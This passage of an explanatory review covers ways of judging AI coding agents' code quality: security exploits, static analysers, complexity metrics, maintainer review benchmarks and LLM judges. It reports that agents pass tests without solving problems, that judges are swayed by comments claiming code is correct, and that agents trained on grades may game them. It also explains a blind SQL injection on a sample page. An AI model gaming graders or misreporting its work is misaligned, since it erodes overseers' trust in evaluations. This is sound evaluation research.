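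Chen, Sun and colleagues then examined agents' results on the 450 valid tasks in GSO and SWE-fficiency. They combined ten sets of public leaderboard results collected up to the end of April 2026. At least one of the ten agents beat the original code on 449 tasks, so finding some way to speed up a program is no longer the difficult part. At least one matched or beat the human patch on 384 tasks, or 85.3%. These figures are based on the best of ten patches, chosen after measuring them all, much as pass@k assumes an oracle, so any one agent would do worse.

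It is harder to tell which agent is best. Eight agents appear on both leaderboards, and the leaderboards order 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. This is partly because SWE-fficiency's scoring formula penalises slow patches so heavily that an agent's ten worst tasks, out of 498, can carry between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. When Chen, Sun and colleagues limited the penalty, six of the eight agents changed rank.

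### Attacking and measuring the club's search page

Both kinds of check work on the club's search page. To test its security, a researcher could put a made-up password hash in the database, enter the malicious search term from the earlier example and see whether the hash appears on the page. The table shows how joint scoring would treat the original page and three alternatives:

| Version of the page | Functional tests | Attack | Joint score |
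|---|---|---|---|
| Original | pass | succeeds | 0 |
| Always shows "No members found" | fail | fails | 0 |
| Uses a placeholder for the search term | pass | fails | 1 |
| Rejects any search containing "UNION" | pass | fails | 1 |

The last version should not get the point. It blocks this attack, which needs the word "UNION", but it still pastes the visitor's text into the database command. An attacker can add a condition so that the page lists Ada Okafor only if the first character of a password hash is "a". The attacker can then recover the whole hash by trying other characters and positions. Adding a second attack of this kind to the check would expose the flaw. BaxBench's calculator exploit tries a list of malicious inputs for the same reason.

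For performance, the researcher could count the database queries in two searches, one with 10 matches and one with 100. The original page sends 11 queries and then 101, while a page that uses a combined query sends one each time. If the query count rises with the number of matches, the page has the slow loop. This check gives the same answer on every machine, and it doesn't need a time limit or a directory of 20,000 members.

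An instruction count would be a poor choice here, because the web server could spend most of the visitor's fifteen seconds waiting for the database.

Accessibility can have an executable check too. A program could open the page in a browser and test whether the search box has a name that a screen reader can announce.

### Flaws that nobody foresaw

An exploit can prove that a program is insecure but not that it is secure, so a joint score is at best an upper limit on the share of solutions that are secure. Fable 5.1's true figure on SusVibes could be below 37.4%, because each task's security tests check for the one flaw that developers found and fixed.

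A secure solution can also fail a security test if the test depends on details of the original fix. Zhao and colleagues checked all their security tests by hand and rewrote the ones that depended on a particular implementation. This makes such failures less likely but can't rule them out, since OpenAI found many faulty tests in benchmarks that engineers had already vetted.

Good executable checks are also scarce. Chen, Huang and colleagues started with 4,993 known vulnerabilities and ended up with 105 tasks. For most of the others, they couldn't establish which commit had introduced the flaw.

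The scarcity of tests matters more outside benchmarks. SusVibes has a security test for every task only because someone had already found the flaw, while a team that receives a new patch from an agent has no such test. Haynes estimates that reviewing Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions by hand would cost about $7,800, at half an hour each and $100 an hour, compared with $672 for running the agent. The review time is a guess, but even at a quarter of that time, the review would cost more than running the agent.

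A team could have a second agent attack each new patch. This would help to the extent that the second agent notices flaws the first one missed. If both agents miss the same kinds of flaws, the attacks will fail and the patch will look secure.

Maintainability is the exception to the claim that every attribute can have an executable check. Attacking or measuring the running page cannot reveal the club's duplicate date function. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe RAL-Bench, which has models write 38 complete applications. They run each application to measure its speed, memory and processor use, and handling of invalid input, but they measure maintainability with a formula that a static analyser computes from the source code. They also judge security by counting the analyser's high-risk warnings,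 although they could have attacked the applications instead. These two static measures make up 60% of the quality score.

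## The view that static analysis is the practical yardstick

Good executable checks are scarce because someone has to write them for each task. A static analyser needs only the source code, so the same program can inspect a ten-line function or a whole repository minutes after an agent writes it. Supporters of static analysis accept that it makes mistakes, but argue that a rough measure that works on all code is more useful than an exact one that works on a few hundred benchmark tasks.

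### Who uses it, and why

One attraction of static analysis is that it can be applied at scale. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 Python, Java and C functions from open-source projects and had three AI models write their own version of each from its description. Analysers could inspect all of the more than three million functions, including the originals, whereas nobody could write an exploit or a speed test for each one.

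Analysers also give repeatable results, because the same version of a tool produces the same warnings for the same code. They can handle large projects, often by hooking into the build process. *ARQ* (2026) contrasts this with methods that rely on a language model alone, most of which look at a single function or a few files. Analysers also cost little, and *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) chose GitHub's CodeQL partly because it is free to use.

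Some companies that sell analysers also use them to grade AI models. Sonar, which makes SonarQube, and Veracode, which sells security scanning, have both published such results. Both have a commercial interest in reporting many flaws in AI-written code, because this helps advertise products that find flaws. GitHub sells the coding assistant Copilot as well as an analyser, so it also has an interest in AI-written code looking good. Kadam cites Sonar's figures as background but doesn't count them as evidence about whether a technique works.

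### From syntax tree to warning

An analyser begins by turning the code into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of each statement fit together. This is the part of the tree for the first database query on the club's search page:

```
call to db.execute
└── +
    ├── +
    │   ├── "SELECT name, ... WHERE name LIKE '%"
    │   └── q
    └── "%'"
```

The simplest rules, such as those in Bandit, a free analyser for Python, look for a suspicious pattern in the syntax tree. *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2023) shows one of Bandit's warnings about code from GPT-4: "Possible SQL injection vector through string-based query construction." The same rule would flag the club's page, because its tree contains an SQL command joined to something else with a plus sign.

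A rule like this doesn't check where `q` comes from, so it would also flag a command that inserts a table name set elsewhere in the program, which no visitor can change.

CodeQL and similar tools can follow the data instead, a method called taint tracking. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, define it with three terms. A source is a place where untrusted data may enter, a sink is an operation that becomes dangerous if such data reaches it, and a sanitiser is a step that makes the data safe. The analyser gives a warning if it finds a path from a source to a sink with no sanitiser on the way. On the search page, it would proceed as follows:

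1. `request.args.get("q", "")` returns whatever the visitor typed, so it is a source.
2. The program stores this text in `q`, and the analyser marks `q` as tainted.
3. The plus signs join `q` to the SQL command, so the whole command is now tainted.
4. The command reaches `db.execute`, which is a sink. Nothing has made the text safe, so the analyser reports SQL injection.

The query inside the loop gets no warning, because it uses a placeholder.

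Taint tracking would also flag the version of the page that rejects any search containing "UNION", because the analyser detects the open path from the visitor's input to the database without needing to find a working attack.

The method depends on lists of sources and sinks, which people mostly write by hand. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in cron-utils, a Java library for handling schedules. When a user enters an invalid schedule, the library puts the text into an error message and passes the message to a function in another library, which runs any commands it finds there. CodeQL missed the flaw because its lists, which covered more than 360 popular Java library modules, didn't include this function as a sink.

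Static rules exist, or could exist, for the search page's other flaws too:

| Flaw | What a rule could look for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Visitor's text reaching a database command | Finds it |
| Slow loop | A database call inside a loop | Finds it, but also flags loops that only ever run twice |
| Unlabelled search box | A form field without a label | Finds it |
| Duplicate date function | Two similar stretches of code | Finds it only if the agent's version resembles the original |

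The last row matters because no test of the running page can expose the duplicate. If `format_date` calls a library function and `nice_date` assembles the date by hand, a tool that compares the text of the two functions will probably miss it too.

### Four measures of complexity

To measure maintainability, researchers often skip individual rules and compute a number meant to show how hard the code is to work with. Cyclomatic complexity and cognitive complexity are the easiest of these to calculate by hand.

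Cyclomatic complexity is the number of points where the code can branch, plus one. Cognitive complexity, which Sonar introduced in 2017, also adds a penalty when one branch sits inside another, because readers have to keep the outer conditions in mind. Suppose the club charges active members extra if they have ever paid late:

```python
def fee(member):
    if member.active:
        for payment in member.payments:
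            if payment.late:
                return 25
    return 20
```

| | Cyclomatic | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 0 |
| `if member.active` | 1 | 1 |
| `for payment in ...` | 1 | 2 |
| `if payment.late` | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **4** | **6** |

If the function instead began with `if not member.active: return 20`, the loop would no longer be nested inside a condition. The cyclomatic complexity would still be 4, but the cognitive complexity would fall from 6 to 4.

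Halstead volume measures the amount of code by its symbols (operators and operands) rather than its lines. Code with N symbols in total, n of them different, has a volume of N × log₂ n. The statement `total = price + tax` has five symbols, all different, so its volume is 5 × log₂ 5, or about 11.6.

The Maintainability Index combines several of these numbers. In its classic form it is

171 − 5.2 ln(volume) − 0.23 × (cyclomatic complexity) − 16.2 ln(lines of code)

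and a higher value is supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain. Most of it is a measure of length. If a function with a cyclomatic complexity of 4 doubles in lines, volume and complexity, its index falls by about 16 points. The extra lines account for 11 of those points, the extra volume for 4 and the extra branches for 1.

None of these numbers would raise concern about the club's search function. It has one loop and no conditions, so its cognitive complexity is 1 and its cyclomatic complexity is 2, below a common upper limit of 10.

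### Ninety-two rules for better code

*SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on static rules. Its 188 tasks ask an agent to improve existing Python code without changing what it does, for example by adding documentation or simplifying the logic. Each task comes from a pull request in which a human developer made such an improvement.

The benchmark has 92 rules in five groups: documentation, error handling, use of libraries, coding style and logic. Some rules require a feature, such as a description at the top of each function. Others forbid one, such as an error handler that doesn't specify which errors it catches. Others set a limit, such as a cyclomatic complexity of at most 10. An agent's score on a task is the change in the percentage of rules in the relevant group that the code satisfies. There are 19 documentation rules, so an agent gains 21.05 percentage points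 if its changes make the code satisfy four more of them.

Before scoring a revision, the benchmark runs task-specific checks that the code still works. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models, did best, with 70.0% of its valid outputs passing every check. The software around the model mattered a great deal. GPT-4.1 passed 66.3% of the time with Aider and 4.8% with mini-SWE-agent, both open-source agents.

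Among revisions that passed, several agents beat the human developers' average on documentation, error handling, library use or style. None did so on logic, where the best agent gained an average of 1.3 points and the humans 1.5. With 14 logic rules, each rule is worth about 7 points, so the gap is about one rule in every 36 revisions. The comparison also favours the humans, because Xue and colleagues kept only pull requests that had raised the score.

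To find those pull requests, Xue and colleagues used keywords to select merged pull requests that seemed to be about these five kinds of improvement, and scored 226,955 changed files. The score rose for 3.0% of the files, fell for 3.3% and stayed the same for 93.4%. Keywords are a crude filter, and many of the changes may not have been improvements. But the rules also don't measure much of what developers do. Cutting a function's complexity from 30 to 11 adds nothing to the score, while cutting it from 11 to 10 adds a point. A description that misstates a function's purpose can satisfy the same rules as an accurate one.

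### What a single score hides

RAL-Bench, in which models write complete applications, goes a step further and combines five attributes into one number. Pan and colleagues compute it as

0.36 × maintainability + 0.24 × security + 0.16 × robustness + 0.12 × efficiency + 0.12 × resource use

Robustness is the share of tests the application passes among those with invalid or unusual input. The order of the weights follows a survey in which experts ranked quality attributes. All five measures run from 0 to 1, and four of them compare the application with the human-written original.

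The maintainability score is r / (1 + r), where r is the application's Maintainability Index divided by the original's, so code exactly as maintainable as the original gets only 0.5. The human original would therefore score only 0.82 overall. An application that failed every test of its behaviour would still get 0.42 if it matched the original on the two static measures, which is more than two of the sixteen models scored.

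The single number also puts GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from late 2025. The table gives the scores as percentages:

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests passed | 29.8 | 43.9 |
| **Quality score** | **55.1** | **50.6** |
| Maintainability | 36.9 | 31.5 |
| Security | 97.4 | 76.8 |
| Robustness | 79.6 | 66.4 |
| Efficiency | 29.8 | 43.7 |
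| Resource use | 17.6 | 41.2 |

Gemini leads by 2.4 weighted points on the three measures that run the application, but GPT-3.5 Turbo wins overall because it leads by 6.9 on the two static measures. Its applications do less of what the task required, and an analyser finds less to flag in a program that does less. Both models are now obsolete, but the formula would score newer ones the same way.

Pan and colleagues publish the five parts next to the total, so readers can see this for themselves. They also tried other formulas. Giving all five attributes equal weight hardly changed the order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order). When they based the total on ranks instead, the correlation fell to 0.64, and only one of the top three models stayed in the top three.

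### How many flaws the analysers find

To test CodeQL, Li and colleagues collected 120 known vulnerabilities from 120 Java projects, which averaged 300,000 lines of code, and checked each vulnerability by hand. CodeQL found 27 of them. About 90% of its warnings counted as false alarms, although some may have been real flaws that nobody had recorded.

The test may be harder for CodeQL than everyday use, because the projects' developers had already missed these flaws and may have used analysers to find and fix others. CodeQL might therefore find a larger share of the flaws in code that an agent has just written.

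Li and colleagues' own tool, also called IRIS, has a language model write the missing lists of sources and sinks and then filter the warnings. With GPT-4, it found 55 of the 120 vulnerabilities, with a false alarm rate of 85%. The *IRIS* project has since added 93 more to the collection.

More recent results for CodeQL are no better. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), it found 16 of the 49 Java vulnerabilities in one group, giving 199 warnings, and gave no warnings on another group of 17. It found 10% of resource leaks, in which a program opens something such as a file and never closes it. INFERROI, a tool that uses a language model, found 66% with GPT-5.4. The tools based on language models also found most of what the traditional analysers found.

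Taint tracking can't detect some flaws, however complete its lists are. *ARQ* points out that most types of vulnerability in C and C++ depend on when the program frees a piece of memory and which variables refer to it. Following data from a source to a sink doesn't reveal either.

So an absence of warnings is weak evidence that code is secure, and a single warning is weak evidence that it isn't.

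### When two analysers disagree

Alrashedy and colleagues ran Bandit and CodeQL on programs written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama. They report that Bandit flagged between 28% and 46% of the code and CodeQL between 9.1% and 17%. Their detailed results cover a wider range, up to 48.5% for Bandit and 32.2% for CodeQL.

A difference in level would be tolerable if the tools at least agreed on which model was safest. On one of the three sets of prompts, LLMSecEval, they ranked the models in exactly opposite orders:

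| Share of programs flagged | Bandit | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2% | 18.1% |
| CodeLlama | 28.6% | 20.7% |

With only 150 prompts, some of these gaps could be due to chance. But GPT-4 would have ranked as the least secure of the three using Bandit alone, and as the most secure using CodeQL alone. The models are long out of date, but the problem lies in the analysers, so it would affect a comparison of newer models too.

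Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. Bandit, for instance, warns about web requests with no time limit, which are careless but often harmless. Neither result shows how many of the programs an attacker could have exploited, since nobody attacked them.

### Complexity and length

The complexity measures have a different weakness. Improta and colleagues calculated how closely each one tracks the number of quality warnings that a function receives from other static rules. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 if two quantities are unrelated and 1 or −1 if one always rises or falls with the other. They then repeated the calculation with an adjustment for length, which in effect compares functions with the same number of lines. These are the results for human-written Java:

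| | Unadjusted | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | about 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Depth of nesting | about 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Halstead volume | about 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Maintainability Index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

Length explained nearly all of the relationship, because longer functions have more room for problems and also score as more complex. For security warnings, no measure had an adjusted correlation stronger than 0.21 in any language, for human or AI code.

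This matters when comparing people with AI models, because the models' functions were about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues attribute the models' better Maintainability Index to shorter functions rather than better engineering.

The study compares one kind of static result with another, and a warning is not a confirmed bug, so it doesn't prove that complexity is harmless. Research with human readers gives cognitive complexity more support. Kadam cites an analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 pieces of code, in which readers tended to take longer over code with higher cognitive complexity and to find it harder. The link with whether they understood the code correctly was less clear. Kadam also cites an experiment in which the Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions, and code with a high index stopped working correctly after a change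 in requirements.

Counting warnings also has problems, because a single rule can dominate the total. In Python, an underscore at the start of a name marks something as internal to its class, and the analyser Pylint warns when outside code uses it, though experienced developers often do this on purpose. This rule produced 202,259 of the 429,247 warnings on human-written Python. Code from DeepSeek-Coder, one of the AI models, had 319,643 warnings, very few of them from this rule. The human-written code therefore has more warnings than DeepSeek-Coder's when the rule is included, but fewer (about 227,000) when it is left out.

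Broken code can even look clean to an analyser. About 16% of the C functions from another model, Qwen2.5-Coder, were missing or too malformed for the analyser to read. Such functions get no security warnings, which helped give Qwen the lowest total of security warnings among the four.

### How supporters would use the results

Supporters can accept most of this and still defend the yardstick, because many of the failures come from adding up warnings that have little in common. Kadam recommends reporting results separately for each tool and each type of flaw. Readers could then ignore the underscore rule, or see that Bandit's higher count comes partly from warnings about missing time limits.

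A second piece of advice is to combine tools. Researchers who want few false alarms can count only the flaws on which two analysers agree, but they will miss more. In the LLMSecEval results for GPT-4, CodeQL flagged only 10.1% of programs, so the two tools could have agreed on flaws in no more than that. Counting a flaw when either tool reports it misses fewer flaws but produces more false alarms. Combining different methods can also cover more types of weakness. *Security of LLM-generated Code* set out to look for the 25 most dangerous types, but CodeQL covered only some of them, so the paper used GPT-4o as a second detector.

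Supporters also suggest using the results to track trends rather than to judge code in absolute terms. An analyser that misses three quarters of all flaws can still show whether a project is getting better or worse, as long as it misses the same share each time. A team can run the same version of the tool on every change, whereas writing attacks by hand for every change would be far too much work.

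Counting warnings is a poor way to measure quality if most of the warnings are false. Suppose a project has 200 flaws, and the analyser finds 50 of them and gives 450 false alarms. If the team halves the number of flaws, the analyser finds 25, but the 450 false alarms remain, so the total falls by only 5%, from 500 to 475. A slight change in coding style could easily hide that drop.

The trend is much easier to see when warnings are reported by type of flaw than in a tool's total. Suppose a well-designed rule for SQL injection finds 50 flaws and gives 10 false alarms. If the number of flaws halves and the false alarms stay the same, the rule's warnings fall from 60 to 35, or by 42%. A team could reasonably track a rule like that, and even block any change that triggers it.

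Trends also become unreliable when the agent can see the analyser's warnings while it works, or when its developers train it to avoid them. The number of warnings may then fall just because the agent has learned what the tool flags. Kadam therefore recommends that every comparison include at least one measure not used in producing the code, and that people review a sample of the code to check the automated scores.

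## The view that a reviewer's judgement is the standard

In open-source projects, maintainers decide whether code is good enough to merge or needs changes. Some researchers want to judge coding agents by the same standard, because maintainers have to look after the code once it is merged and know the project's unwritten rules. A maintainer of the club's website would probably recognise `nice_date` as a copy of `format_date`, a duplication that tests and static analysers can miss. The maintainer could also weigh the page's flaws against one another, and might refuse to merge the page until the security hole is fixed but allow the slow loop to be fixed later.

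Review takes time, though, and reviewers disagree. Much of the research is therefore about how to measure their judgement fairly and whether a language model can stand in for them.

### What maintainers would have merged

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared passing the tests with getting code merged. It recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

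The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection. Patches that failed the benchmark's tests counted as rejected.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so even good code often fails a second review. METR therefore divides every merge rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

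Across the five models, the adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So the maintainers would have merged roughly four in ten of the agents' passing patches, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human ones.

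The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 30 points. Fussy reviewers don't explain the gap either. METR also tried passing any patch that the maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches then passed, and the agents' results hardly changed.

The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest had a single reviewer, its figure may partly reflect one person's strictness.

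Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for instance verbose or out of line with the project's conventions. The mix varied by model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem.
- Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor code.
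- Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Better tests could have caught those errors, so only some of the rejections are evidence that code needs a reviewer.

METR may also have overstated the gap by assuming that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where valid work had failed the tests. But OpenAI's audit found that correct solutions fail many tests in the same benchmark.

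The evidence on progress is weaker. The merge rate rose more slowly than the test score by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant only at the 10% level. Among models that led the field at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn alone the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas human developers usually respond to several rounds of comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, but they were asked to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. In an earlier review, METR's own staff assessed only one model on 18 tasks.

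The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and The Decoder notes that stronger models were already in use when the study appeared. More recent evidence comes from benchmarks that turn a maintainer's judgement into a list of checks.

### Writing the maintainer's judgement down

METR's method needs maintainers to review every new model's patches. FrontierCode, a benchmark released in June 2026 by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, avoids this by having maintainers write down in advance what they would look for. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each. Its task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Agents also get general guidelines on testing and style, but must work out the rest from the code.

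Each task has a rubric of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet before the maintainer would merge it. Blockers cover correctness, and sometimes speed or how much of the project the patch changes. Other criteria, such as readability, affect the score but wouldn't stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

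For the club's search page, a maintainer might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Original page | Page with a placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right members (blocker) | 4 | yes | yes |
| Resists a malicious search term (blocker) | 3 | no | yes |
| Uses `format_date` | 2 | no | no |
| Labels the search box | 1 | no | no |
| **Score** | **10** | **0** | **7** |

If the maintainer had made the use of `format_date` a blocker, the second version would score zero too. Scores therefore depend a lot on what each maintainer considers essential.

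FrontierCode checks what it can with tests and other programs. To check that the agent's own tests are useful, it runs them on the original code, where they must fail. If a good solution uses different function names from those in the hidden tests, a language model adapts the tests. This addresses one of the faults OpenAI found in older benchmarks. A language model also judges more subjective qualities, such as whether the code is idiomatic.

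The rubrics have to withstand attempts to cheat. Each author tries to get a passing score with a bad solution, then tries to write a good solution that the rubric rejects.

One task asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings, and for its use throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8, the top model at launch, consistently handled messages of several lines like this, in simplified form:

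```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

The second line goes straight to the error output, where `LOG_WARNING` currently sends its text too. The user sees the right message, so no test of the output fails. But if a developer later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

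Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on October 27, adds harder tasks from more projects, including security fixes and performance improvements. It has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. If the task describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar piece of code nearby, for example, the agent should fix both. These are some of the scores, with each model at its best reasoning setting:

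| | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

A score of 45.5% can understate the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Mergeable patches lose points for minor faults, so the share that clears every blocker must be at least as high as the score. If 60% of patches cleared the blockers and earned three quarters of the points on average, the score would be 45%.

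Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells a coding agent and trains its own models. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised that model with its score on FrontierCode 1.1. Of the eight models Cognition compared, SWE-2 came third on that version but sixth on version 2.0. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, which Cognition keeps private so that they don't end up in training data. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists FrontierCode 2.0 as one of the two coding tests in its widely used index of AI models. Since version 1.1, runs that looked up a solution online score zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

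Lu and colleagues say that a maintainer would approve any patch that satisfies the rubric, but they don't report a blind review like METR's to confirm it. A rubric makes one maintainer's judgement repeatable without showing that a second maintainer would agree.

### Rules buried in old code reviews

Maintainers have for years explained their unwritten rules in comments on other people's pull requests. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected such rules, which they call design constraints, from six projects and used them to grade agents.

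One of their examples comes from Django, where a database query was returning duplicates. An early patch removed them by calling `distinct()`. It passed the tests and the maintainers merged it, but they later took it out because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose one that used `Exists()` instead. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it also used `distinct()` and passed every test in SWE-bench.

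Yu and colleagues built their benchmark, SWE-Shield, from review discussions. A language model split the discussions into individual suggestions, checked whether the final code had adopted them, and then grouped related suggestions into constraints, each with a note on when it applies. Two experts examined a sample of 374 constraints and accepted 90.4% as valid. Annotators checked whether each constraint was relevant to the issue it was matched with, which left 1,787 constraints for 495 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

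Three language models then vote on whether a patch satisfies a constraint, violates it or does something to which it doesn't apply. Yu and colleagues tested seven combinations of agent and model:

| | Passed the tests | Passed and satisfied every applicable constraint |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, on SWE-Bench Pro issues | 42.7% | 22.5% |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, on SWE-bench Verified issues | 77.0% | 34.6% |

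Across all seven, between 35% and 53% of the patches that passed the tests also satisfied every applicable constraint. Some of the others broke no constraint because none applied to them. Of all patches, including those that failed the tests, 36% to 43% broke at least one constraint. Passing the tests had almost no statistical connection with satisfying the constraints, so passing patches probably broke them at about the same rate.

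Agents violated somewhat fewer constraints after being shown the relevant ones and asked to revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate, for example, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. No model got below 30%, and all but GPT-5 passed fewer tests after revising.

There are several reasons to treat these figures with caution. The language models' verdicts matched those of human experts 80.8% of the time. If the models misjudge a fifth of violations and a fifth of non-violations, a true violation rate of 33% would show up as 40%. Some constraints also come from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue, and a competent developer might not have guessed them before that review. Yu and colleagues noticed that some of the human patches break the constraints too, but they don't say how many, so there is no human rate to compare with. The agents also used models from 2025, which stronger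 ones have since replaced.

### Language models as judges

FrontierCode and SWE-Shield both use an LLM judge, a language model that grades code, because people can't review every patch from every model. How well such judges agree with people depends greatly on what they are asked.

Language models do badly when asked how readable code is. Kadam cites CoReEval, a benchmark on which language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. An older formula that computes readability from features of the code reached 0.31 for Java. However, *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) cites the same benchmark as evidence that language models are valid judges of readability.

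People don't agree very well either. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), developers rated 120 AI-written methods and often differed, despite guidance on what to look for. In earlier studies, human raters' scores correlated at about 0.5 with the average rating, so 0.5 is a fairer target for a judge than 1. The CoReEval results are well below that.

Judges also struggle to tell good code from code that merely works. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) tested this on a scale where 0% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The judges scored 5–15%, while conventional rule-based measures scored 25–33%. On a task with verifiable answers, most judges scored above 75%.

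Judges do better on narrow questions. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a judge and several human experts used the same criteria to decide whether code broke an explicit requirement, and the judge agreed with the human majority 85.2% of the time. *SWE Atlas* (2026) breaks its rubrics into items that each cover one thing and make sense on their own. When Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the items. This shows only that chance plays little part in the grades, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

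### Renamed variables and boastful comments

Judges can also be swayed by details that have nothing to do with the question. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked six models whether solutions to programming problems were correct. They then altered the solutions without changing what the code did and asked again. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Python:

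| Change to the code | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| Variable names replaced with random letters | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| Comment added that reads "correct code" | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Comments added that describe a different task | 48.7% | 14.5% |

Meaningless variable names made the judge more lenient, although they make code harder for people to follow. All six models reacted to such changes, even when Moon and colleagues told them to write test cases before giving a verdict.

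Those models are obsolete, but the problem remains. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tests for it by, for example, attaching a long self-justifying note to one of two solutions without changing the code. Kadam reports that judges' decisions on software tasks change with such cues.

A judge of readability should respond to names and comments. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), language models gave their highest scores to the two best-documented pieces of code, which is reasonable if the documentation is accurate. It becomes a problem when a judge rewards comments whether or not they help the reader.

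Judges can also have different tastes from developers. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) examined 11 themes that correspond to established quality criteria, and on 6 of them at least one judge's preferences differed from developers'. In one example, people chose a solution that stated the starting case explicitly, while five of eight judges preferred a more compact one.

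### When to trust a judge

Kadam would use a judge for aspects of readability that other measures miss, but only after calibrating it against people and controlling for length and presentation. The studies above suggest how a team could do this:

- **Let people write the criteria.** A judge that sees only the search page's code can't know that `format_date` exists in another file. It can easily answer a rubric item that asks whether the page uses `format_date`.
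- **Compare the judge with a second person.** If two maintainers agree on 75% of patches, a judge that agrees with each of them 75% of the time is about as good as another maintainer. Demanding 95% would make little sense.
- **Try to fool it.** The team can rename variables, add a boastful comment or pad the code with a function that nothing calls, and then ask the same question about correctness again. Every verdict that changes is an error.
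- **Repeat the checks when agents improve.** As *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found, judges wrongly accept more patches from stronger agents, so a judge that worked well last year may now be too lenient.

It also helps to use a judge from a different model family than the agent, in case the judge favours code that resembles its own. These precautions matter more if developers use the judge's grades as training rewards, because the agent may then learn to get higher grades without writing better code.

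### What human reviewers miss

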